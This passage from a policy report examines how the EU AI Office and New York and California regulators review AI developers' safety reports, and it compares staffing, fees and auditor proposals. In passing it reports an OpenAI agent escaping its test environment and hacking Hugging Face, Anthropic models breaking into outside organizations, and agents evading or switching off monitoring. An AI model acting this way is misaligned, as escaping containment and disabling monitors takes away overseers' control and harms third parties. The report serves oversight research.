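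### Powers since August 2026

The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the office could only ask companies to cooperate until its enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026.

| Article of the AI Act | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand technical documentation, reports on a model and other information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do it, with access that can extend to the source code |
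| 93 | Require a company to comply or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| 101 | Fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the first three as steps on a ladder. The office can evaluate a model when the documents leave questions open, or when its scientific advisers formally warn of a serious risk. A company can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding, as it does in competition cases. For Alphabet, Google's parent, the maximum fine would exceed €9 billion. Article 101 applies the same 3 percent limit to withholding documents or access, although Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1 percent.

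Unlike a drug company, an AI developer can release a model without prior approval, and the office must then find grounds to act. A Commission spokesman said on September 11, 2026, that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). That would be hard in practice, because European businesses would lose a tool they rely on, and the Commission could not retrieve copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

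The office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues", according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Companies generally have until August 2, 2027, to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

### The model report

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Act adds duties for models that may pose "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must test such a model, including by simulated attack, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the main risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control,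 cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 explains how a company can meet these duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the voluntary code, but Meta has not. The Commission has warned companies that don't sign to expect more frequent and more detailed requests for information.

Under the code's safety and security chapter, a company sends the office two kinds of confidential document. The first is a framework that explains how the company assesses risk across its models and how much risk it will accept. The second is a Safety and Security Model Report for each model. In this report, the company describes the model, documents how it looked for, tested for and reduced risks, and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. It also includes any reports by outside evaluators. The Model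 Report is the closest thing to a new drug application that AI developers now give a government.

The report contains only a little of the raw evidence. For each relevant test, the company must supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and more if the office asks. Five samples can show what a test was like but will usually miss an occasional fault. If a broken software tool spoiled 2 percent of the runs, five samples would have about a 10 percent chance of including a spoiled run (1 − 0.98^5), and a hundred would have an 87 percent chance. Requesting more samples would therefore help the office find such faults, provided it has the staff to read them.

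The timing is also much less favorable than at the FDA. The report is due by the time the company releases the model, and a company acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim version, so reviewers will often be reading about a model that the public is already using. The code sets no deadline for the review, which spares reviewers the rush of a goal date but also means that a report can sit unread without the office missing a target.

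The public sees less of an AI company's safety file than of a drug file. The code asks companies to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The FDA must publish its own assessment after it approves a new drug, but no rule requires the AI Office to publish its own.

### The first requests for information

The office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reports that developers of systemic-risk models were also asked about their extra duties. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said these questions covered how developers stop people or AI from stealing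 a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Some leading developers got no safety questions because the office had already been in close contact with them. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can issue a second one and then a fine.

The most serious requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic. In July an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed soon afterward that its models had broken into three outside organizations during testing. Both companies gave the office documents voluntarily, but the office judged the documents insufficient and used its formal powers (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026, citing Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement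 test over lab incidents*, 2026).

By late November the office had asked the two companies about every case in which a model breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It also wanted information about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Asking for every case, as an auditor would, stops a company from choosing which incidents to describe. But the office still has to trust the company's list unless an employee uses the office's new whistleblower channel or the office's staff can examine the company's records. According to an open letter that Uuk summarizes, the Act's strictest duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity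 to check those claims, including test results and the computing power used.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, and some lawyers think the office therefore has no power over the escapes. The exemption does not extend to "testing in real-world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, so it fits an accidental escape poorly. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the Act, according to Euractiv, though it may have done so only as a precaution. If the lawyers are right, the EU's strongest powers begin too late to cover some of the worst incidents so far, which happened during testing before release.

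No fine or compulsory evaluation of a model had become public by early December 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a conservative German member of the European Parliament, complained in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Four months is a short time for an EU investigation, though. The Commission opened cases against large online platforms within months of gaining its powers over them, but none of those early cases led to a fine in the first year.

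### Counting the reviewers

Published staff numbers differ because some cover the whole office, which also promotes AI in Europe, and others cover only the people who supervise models. In December 2024, Voss counted about 85 employees, around 30 of whom worked on carrying out the Act (*Getting serious about AI rules*, 2024). By spring 2026, the office had more than 140 employees, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of that unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Virkkunen's reply to a parliamentary question (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

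Just before the powers took effect, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a slightly lower figure for the unit that evaluates models. A second unit handles regulation and compliance, and the two together employed 71 people, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

The news site Forkast reported in August that the whole office had about 165 staff, but that number seems to include vacancies. Applications for a round of contract posts closed on September 8. McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reported that 38 more people would begin monitoring AI companies. These are probably the roughly 40 posts that the Commission expects to open in the two units during 2027. If so, the office will have few additional staff for its first months of enforcement, and perhaps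 its first year.

### Pay, passports and paperwork

The office has recruited some well-qualified people. The safety unit's first employee, Jan Brauner, came from Oxford and the research organization RAND, and others came from Google and the UK AI Security Institute. But Transformer's 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* describes several obstacles that more money alone would not remove.

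The pay scale is one reason for the staffing gap. Advertised salaries ran from about $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed, which is far below what AI companies pay. The Commission's pay grades also leave little room for allowances like UK AISI's.

Employees must also be EU citizens, and there is informal pressure to balance nationalities among the 27 member states. Many of Europe's AI specialists have moved to the United States or to cities such as London and Paris, so the office has a small group to choose from. It also asks them to live in Brussels.

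Recruitment takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Senior posts have taken longer. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, some 19 months later, around the time enforcement began. At least two people left the office for UK AISI in 2025, which would be a loss of about 5 percent for a unit of 40.

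The contract posts may speed up hiring but could increase turnover. A temporary employee may leave just after learning how the developers present their evidence, much as the FDA's new reviewers did in the 1990s.

### How many reviewers would be enough?

According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain judged the planned staff and budget inadequate for the expected enforcement work and recommends that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph does not give the calculation behind the number. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts repeated the request in an open letter, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). In 2024, Voss had already called for more than 200 people.

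The FDA's timesheets allow a rough check on staffing. Suppose the office received 30 model reports a year, an invented figure equivalent to ten developers releasing three models each. If each report took 7,849 hours, the FDA's average for a full review of a new drug, the office would need 113 people working only on reports. Staff for incidents, security and legal work could easily bring the total to 160. With 40 people, the office could spend about 2,800 hours on each report, close to what the FDA spends on a drug whose active ingredient it already knows.

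This comparison may well overstate the need. A model report is shorter than a drug application, many tests run automatically, and successive models from one developer have much in common. But AI evaluators are still developing their methods, while the methods for judging a drug trial are decades old. The estimate also depends on what the office intends to do. Forty people can read every report and ask sensible questions, but they could not rerun many of the tests or review thousands of transcripts.

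The target looks achievable. If the 40 new posts are filled and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people at the end of 2027 and would need another 49 by 2030 to reach it. But the compliance unit also has work beyond models. Recent amendments to the Act make the office responsible for supervising many AI products built by the companies that make the underlying models, and each new duty leaves staff less time for the reports.

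### Borrowed experts and their interests

The office makes up for some of the shortage with a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed in June 2026. They can issue the formal warning that leads to an evaluation, and they contributed questions to the requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The panel adds more knowledge than labor. If every member gave one day a month, the office would gain about 720 working days a year, roughly the work of three full-time employees.

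Such experts can have the same ties to developers as UK AISI's staff, so the Act requires panel members to be independent of AI providers and to publish a declaration of interests. Panel members can also have ties to campaign groups. The vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, has led The Future Society, one of the groups behind the open letter urging full enforcement. Companies facing a fine will probably raise this, though it is no reason to distrust the panel's science.

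Specialist testing firms have a more direct conflict of interest. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help, including tests for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. The code also expects developers to use independent outside evaluators for most systemic-risk models. Few firms can do this work, so the same firm may test a model for its developer and soon afterwards for the regulator. It could then lose the developer as a customer if it gives the regulator a harsh report.

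The office's answer is a scoring system for the evaluators that developers use. It would rate their qualifications and their freedom from a developer's financial, managerial or operational influence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The office discussed a proposal with experts from 19 organizations in July 2026 and published its response in October. It chose participants partly for their experience testing models, so some were presumably commenting on standards the office will later apply to them, which is hard to avoid in such a small field. A score can reveal an evaluator's dependence on a developer without removing it. The simplest remedy would be for the office to choose the evaluator and pay it with money collected from the developer.

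Public bodies have fewer commercial ties. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports the Commission department that contains the AI Office, and Anthropic has offered ENISA access to its Mythos model. Anthropic could withdraw that offer, so ENISA may have some of the same reasons as UK AISI to be tactful. The AI Office has less need to be tactful because it can compel access under Article 92. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, already studies large platforms' algorithms for the Commission and has no developers as clients. But it is part of the Commission, as the AI Office is, so it can't independently check the Commission's judgment.

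The office is part of the Commission, not a separate agency (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), so politicians have the last word on its decisions. The Commission wants European companies to adopt AI quickly, and its fines on American technology companies have annoyed President Trump. Even if reviewers found a serious fault in an American model, the Commission could hesitate to act for trade reasons.

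### Taxes now, and a possible model for fees

The AI Office gets its money from the EU budget, which comes mostly from the member states. Transformer cites initial funding of €46.5 million, less than half of what UK AISI started with. Developers pay no supervision fee, and fines go into the general EU budget, so the office gains no money by imposing them. It also competes with the Commission's other priorities for staff posts, however much work developers create for it.

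The Commission already charges companies for similar work under the Digital Services Act. Article 43 of the act requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for their own supervision. The Commission estimates the cost for the coming year and divides it among the services according to their average monthly EU users. No company pays more than 0.05 percent of its worldwide net income for the previous year, so one that earned €10 billion would pay at most €5 million. In 2023, the first year of the fee, the Commission charged about €45 million in total, nearly as much as the AI Office's initial funding.

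Because the cap depends on profit, a company that made a loss pays nothing, however many users it has, and the others cover its share. Meta and TikTok challenged their first bills. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set their fees, because the Commission had put its method for counting users in those individual decisions instead of in a delegated act, a general rule to which the European Parliament and the member states can object. The court kept the fees in force for up to 12 months while the Commission corrected this, and it did not reject the principle of charging companies a fee.

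The system would need changes before it could pay for AI reviewers. The number of users is a poor guide to the work involved, because a popular chatbot may need less scrutiny than a little-used model that is very good at biology. A charge for each model report, or one based on the computing power used in training, would match the workload more closely. The profit cap would also exempt any developer that spent heavily and lost money, even if its models were among the most dangerous.

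The platform fee already applies in principle to one AI developer, OpenAI, because the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. But the law reserves the money for supervising platforms, so the Commission can't use it to pay people to read OpenAI's model reports. The nearest proposal for AI came in November 2025, when the Commission proposed charging companies for the checks it would carry out on certain high-risk AI products before their sale. Those charges would have paid for testing the products but not for supervising the underlying models.

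## New York and California: confidential risk summaries sent to state offices

The EU created a specialist office to read AI developers' safety files, but New York and California gave the job to departments with other main duties. New York's Department of Financial Services supervises banks and insurers, and California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes. Both departments also receive much less than the EU office, mainly incident reports and summaries of the developers' own risk assessments.

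California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026, Hochul signed amendments that brought the act closer to California's law.

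The final text from the New York State Senate covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. "Large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, have the heaviest duties. They must manage "catastrophic" risk, the risk that a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. California and New York use the same definition and require the same public documents, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A large developer must publish a framework for managing these risks and, with each new model, a summary of its risk assessments, which can be given in a system card.

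### What the two offices receive

The confidential reports cover how developers use models inside the company, which the public documents mostly leave out. Keshav Narayan explains in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) that developers often run more advanced models internally than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Most of the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were copies of an unreleased research model.

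| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on another schedule the office accepts |
| Critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Incidents that put lives at immediate risk | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police |
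| Anonymized annual report | From 2027 | From 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The California deadlines and penalty come from a summary by the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). The difference in the first row is important because a developer that wants to report twice a year can do so in California just by notifying the state, while New York can refuse.

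Both states exempt these reports from public records laws. SB 53 also exempts employees' whistleblower reports, according to the text on Counsel Stack. Outsiders can't find out how many reports developers have filed until each state publishes its first annual report, and even then the state will not name the companies.

Incident reports may also be rare, because the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. In New York's law, it covers stolen model weights or a loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California decided the Hugging Face hack did not meet the state's threshold. New York's similar definition would probably exclude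 the hack too. OpenAI might have covered it in a quarterly summary instead, but the public cannot check.

### What a reviewer can check in a summary

Neither law specifies what a summary must contain. A reviewer can still learn from one by comparing it with the developer's published framework and asking about any promised test that is missing. The reviewer can also compare it with the previous quarter's summary and with other developers' summaries, which almost nobody outside the two offices can do. If four companies report that their internal agents sometimes evade monitoring and a fifth doesn't mention the subject, the fifth company's agents may behave better, or the company may not have checked.

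A reviewer can't use a summary to check the judgments behind its figures. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests of whether an internal agent will switch off its monitoring, and the agent tries to do so in 12 of them. The developer's staff decide that a broken tool caused nine of the attempts, so they exclude those runs. The summary then gives a rate of 0.3 percent instead of 1.2 percent. The staff may be right, but only someone who reads the nine transcripts can tell. An FDA reviewer would have the equivalent records for a drug trial.

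A summary may also omit how much testing the developer did. A developer could accurately write "We observed no attempts" after 50 clean runs or after 5,000, but 50 runs can rule out only fairly common misbehavior.

The threat of a penalty discourages outright lies. New York forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those made in good faith that are reasonable in the circumstances. An honest but overconfident decision to exclude nine runs would probably be exempt. The state would also have to discover a lie before punishing it, most likely through a whistleblower.

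Neither law expressly lets the office demand the underlying tests or access to a model. New York's law requires the office to review developers' incident reports but not the summaries. Developers must keep for five years unredacted versions of the documents they publish, but the law has no similar rule for the records behind a confidential summary.

New York could fix some of this without a new law, because the office can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements. It could require each summary to state which model the developer tested, how many times, with which safeguards, and how many runs it excluded. Developers could provide these details with little effort, and reviewers could use them to decide what to ask next. The office appears not to have proposed any rules before it opened registration in November 2026.

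### Two jobs in California and a first hire in New York

The governor's 2026–27 budget proposed two positions and $618,000 a year for Cal OES to receive the reports, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). Legislators had considered SB 53 without an estimate of Cal OES's costs because of late amendments to the bill. In March, the subcommittee's staff recommended leaving the budget request open.

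Two people are probably enough to read the summaries, but they could not do much more than that. If five developers each sent four summaries a year, two full-time employees would have 208 paid hours per summary, some of which would go to handling incidents and writing the annual report. A review that took as many hours as the FDA's average for a new drug would occupy both of them for almost two years.

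The budget proposal included eight positions and $2.2 million for the state's Department of Justice, which enforces the law. But lawyers can sue over a misleading summary only after technical staff have worked out that it is misleading.

State law already required Cal OES to analyze the threats that generative AI poses to critical infrastructure (Public.Law's *Government Code section 11549.65*), and its cybersecurity center runs the reporting portal (Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). Cal OES has also hired Michael Chen, who worked on AI policy at Oxford and helped write Ziosi and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53. It competes with AI companies for such people. According to the report's list of contributors, another of its writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

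New York's office, called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), started later than California's. Its first full-time employee is the deputy director, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who ran compliance at an AI security company, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. Hochul announced the appointment on September 21, a little over three months before the law takes effect. Gilman's background suits the job of making companies file the right documents on time, but the office will need people with different expertise to judge whether a test for biological weapons risk was hard enough.

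The state attorney general, Letitia James, announced a separate AI enforcement unit on November 17 and was still hiring for it, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports.

The Department of Financial Services has experience as a demanding supervisor. The law firm Jones Walker points to the department's aggressive enforcement of cybersecurity rules at financial companies and expects AI developers to face similarly detailed document requests, which would go well beyond reading summaries. But the department would have to rely on its rulemaking power to make such requests, because the RAISE Act gives the office no explicit right to examine a developer.

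States could also share the work. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the two laws with a similar one in Illinois, and Keshav Narayan suggests that New York pass reports to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. New York's law permits this and keeps the reports confidential. A specialist in one state might catch something that a lawyer in another had missed, although reviewers in every state would be reading the same summary.

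### How New York charges developers

California planned to pay for its two positions from general taxation, while New York charges large developers. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires them to pay "in pro rata shares" for all the direct and indirect costs of administering the law. The department sets the amount. The clause contains no cap and no stated basis for calculating the shares.

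Suppose the office costs $5 million a year and five large developers register. This table uses invented revenues to compare two ways of dividing that cost among them.

| Developer | Annual revenue | Equal shares | Shares by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50 billion | $1 million | $2.5 million |
| B | $30 billion | $1 million | $1.5 million |
| C | $15 billion | $1 million | $750,000 |
| D | $4 billion | $1 million | $200,000 |
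| E | $1 billion | $1 million | $50,000 |

Developer E pays 20 times as much under equal shares as when fees are split by revenue, but that is still only 0.1 percent of its revenue. Splitting fees by revenue means small companies pay less, but one developer then provides half the office's money. If the office's costs doubled, every bill would double. At $454,000 per employee, the Institute for Progress's estimate for the federal testing center, $5 million would support about 11 people.

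The department already charges banks and insurers in much the same way. Section 206 of the state's Financial Services Law also requires them to cover the department's operating expenses, "including all direct and indirect costs". Insurers pay in proportion to the premiums they collect in New York, so a company with 2 percent of the premiums pays 2 percent of the bill. For banks, the head of the department chooses proportions that are "just and reasonable". The AI clause uses the same term as the insurers' rule, "pro rata", but doesn't specify a measure, so the office will probably have to choose one by rule.

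A developer cannot legally operate a frontier model in New York unless it has registered and paid its share. The fine for failing to register is only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, so the ban on operating is the stronger deterrent. Unlike the FDA's drug fees, the charge does not expire every five years, and developers have no formal role in negotiating how the office uses it. The legislature must still approve the department's spending.

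This arrangement lets New York hire reviewers without competing for tax money. But it pays only for administering the duties in the law, which do not include testing models. An office that wanted to hire testers might first have to show that its duties required them.

### Laws that promised transparency

Supporters of the two laws can reply that the laws promised transparency, not expert review. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presented SB 53 in 2025 as a transparency requirement, and the New York legislature declared that its intent was "to create more transparency". On this view, the laws work by requiring companies to write down and publish their safety practices, and by penalizing companies that ignore them. Academics and journalists can read the published frameworks, and a small office can collect the material that companies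 don't publish.

This is a good defense of the public documents, but it works less well for the confidential summaries, which help only if someone in the state office can understand and question them. New York's legislators also wrote that incident reporting lets the government "monitor effectively", which requires more than receiving reports. Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, but they call the approach "trust but verify", with public bodies checking what companies claim. They conclude that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

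The state government now wants to go further. In September 2026, after the summer's hacking incidents, Governor Gavin Newsom told agencies to draw up new safety plans, reviving parts of a tougher bill he had vetoed two years before, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations, published in November, include state safety standards, mandatory independent testing from training through to release, wider incident reporting, and a power to order a dangerous model shut down, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state's Government Operations Agency consulted Cal OES and four outside experts on the recommendations. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the next governor and the legislature will decide what to do with them.

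### Federal attempts to override the states

President Trump wants a single, lighter national policy. His executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would hold back American innovation. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress. The broadest draft bill has almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

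The argument that state AI laws create a patchwork of rules is weaker against these two laws than against state AI laws in general, because New York rewrote its law to match California's. The remaining differences, such as the incident deadlines and New York's registration and charges, are a modest burden for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. New York's law also lets developers follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting, if one is adopted, as long as they send the state a copy. It has no similar provision for the quarterly summaries, and no federal law requires developers to submit anything like them.

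## Who should pay for AI reviewers?

New York will bill developers for the staff who read their reports, but those staff will see little more than summaries. Private evaluators invited by the developers have done some of the fullest outside reviews of confidential safety files. In 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies, along with officials and researchers, proposed other ways to organize and pay for this work.

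### Evaluators that developers invite

METR, a research nonprofit in California, is best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI models can complete on their own. Since 2025 it has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company assesses the chance that its models will cause a catastrophe.

According to METR (2025), for the first review Anthropic shared an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by its models and a draft critique of that report by one of its own teams. It also answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar unredacted report on the model Claude Opus 4.6 and used four criteria to judge what Anthropic had removed from the public version (METR, 2026).

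Two months later METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about the danger of models automating AI research. This time METR saw another internal critique and five passages missing from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, according to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (METR, 2026).

This access let METR check whether the redactions hid anything important and whether Anthropic had answered its own staff's criticisms. In both 2026 cases, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and wrote a second review of the changes. But Anthropic decided which internal materials to share, and METR could not demand the test records behind an answer. METR tries to mark each conclusion that rests on nonpublic evidence, so readers at least know where they have to rely on METR's judgment.

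The March review came out 29 days after the version of the report it assessed. Three people working on it full time throughout would have spent about 500 hours in total, a sixteenth of the FDA's average for a full review of a new drug. The team size is hypothetical, and a risk report is much shorter than a drug application, but the comparison suggests how much less checking such a review can involve.

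METR relies on donations and has declined payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. A company therefore can't punish a harsh review by withholding a fee, but it can decline to share its next report. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that companies now grant such access at their own discretion, under nondisclosure agreements and one release at a time.

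The terms companies give outside reviewers can improve. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered the risks of using AI inside those companies. METR said the companies had given it more direct access to nonpublic information, and more editorial independence, than in earlier projects. It wants the whole industry to adopt regular outside assessments of this kind.

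### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

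The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

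Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute without seeing the messages. A company can legitimately fire someone for mishandling sensitive information, even if the recipient is a safety evaluator. But whether or not OpenAI was right, other employees may now hesitate to answer an evaluator's awkward questions. If the law specified what staff may tell an approved evaluator, employees would not have to guess, and a company would find it harder to use a confidentiality rule as a pretext.

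### When a company hires its own auditor

Donations are unlikely to pay for a thorough review of every important model. The simplest alternative is for each developer to hire an auditor, as public companies hire accountants. This gives the auditor a reason to keep the client happy, and there would be another problem even if every auditor were honest.

Suppose three auditors use different methods and would find a certain serious fault with probabilities of 30, 50 and 70 percent. If somebody picks the auditor at random, the chance of finding the fault is 50 percent. If the developer learns which auditor is least likely to find faults and always hires that one, the chance falls to 30 percent, without any auditor lying or softening a report.

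The best evidence on who should pay reviewers comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. Those auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories then cut their pollution.

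The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment and how much from the rechecks. Two competent people may also disagree about whether an AI model is safe, whereas a second inspector can settle a smokestack reading by measuring again. Still, the effect was large, and few other experiments test whether it matters who pays an auditor.

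Nguyen and colleagues cite credit rating agencies as a warning. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated those bonds, and the crisis badly damaged public trust in the ratings.

### A private regulator that industry pays for

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a new body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a self-regulatory organization, a private body that writes and enforces rules for an industry under government supervision. Stockbrokers pay for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees it.

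In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis wants the AI body to have "substantial" funding, probably mostly from industry, to hire excellent staff and afford the computing power for large tests. Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before going on sale in the United States. The body would eventually write its own secret tests so that developers could not train their models to pass them.

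To spend as many hours on one model as the FDA spends on an average review of a new drug, the body would need about 45 people working full time for the whole 30-day window. Automated tests might need far fewer people, but evidence from drug approvals suggests that deadlines can lead reviewers to miss things.

In an interview with Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026), Hassabis said that most of the watchdog's board should be independent members, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor. He hoped to have the watchdog running by the end of the year. A week later, Kahn reported in *A FINRA for AI* (2026) that the idea was gaining support.

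Days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering a similar one, in a story Claims Journal reprinted as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the proposal, and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it. Industry would pay for the regulator, which would report to the SEC. According to a Chinese summary of the story, 杨's *报道：美国考虑设立独立AI监管机构*, it was not yet clear how the regulator would receive the money or what tests it would run.

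The most detailed version is *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). Mark Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who once worked in the White House budget office, had already proposed an AI self-regulatory organization in April. Under his plan, any company with a model trained on at least 10^26 computing operations would have to join. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but would get no vote. Enforcement staff would audit developers' practices, from how they choose training data to how they monitor models after release, and would test models meant only for internal use.

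Thomas proposes collecting the money from companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. The organization would set its own budget, subject to its supervisor's approval. Congress would set a minimum and maximum levy as a share of spending on computing. If that spending were $200 billion a year (an invented figure), a 0.05 percent levy would raise $100 million.

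The board would have two or three more independent members than industry members. All the developers would elect the industry members together, so no company would have a seat of its own. A candidate for an independent seat would need the votes of a majority of the industry members and a majority of the sitting independent members. Members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. The supervisor could veto new candidates.

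This voting rule would keep out people whom developers find partisan or incompetent, but it would also let developers block a critic they merely dislike. Over the years, the independent members might end up being people industry is comfortable with, even though none of them has a financial tie to it. Thomas acknowledges that somebody else would have to choose the first independent members, because no members would be in place yet to vote on them.

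### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

A proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, is closer to the Gujarat experiment. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, calls for a federal clearinghouse to accredit private auditors, set minimum standards for them and assign them to developers. Developers that opted in would pay fees to fund the system.

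The clearinghouse would prevent developers from choosing a lenient auditor. It would also employ fewer experts than a government testing center, because private firms would do the audits. The fees are its weak point, because if a developer can opt out after a severe report, auditors may worry about losing income, even though no single developer hires them. Congress could fix that by making the fees compulsory, or by denying government contracts to developers that stay out.

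### Evaluators inside the labs

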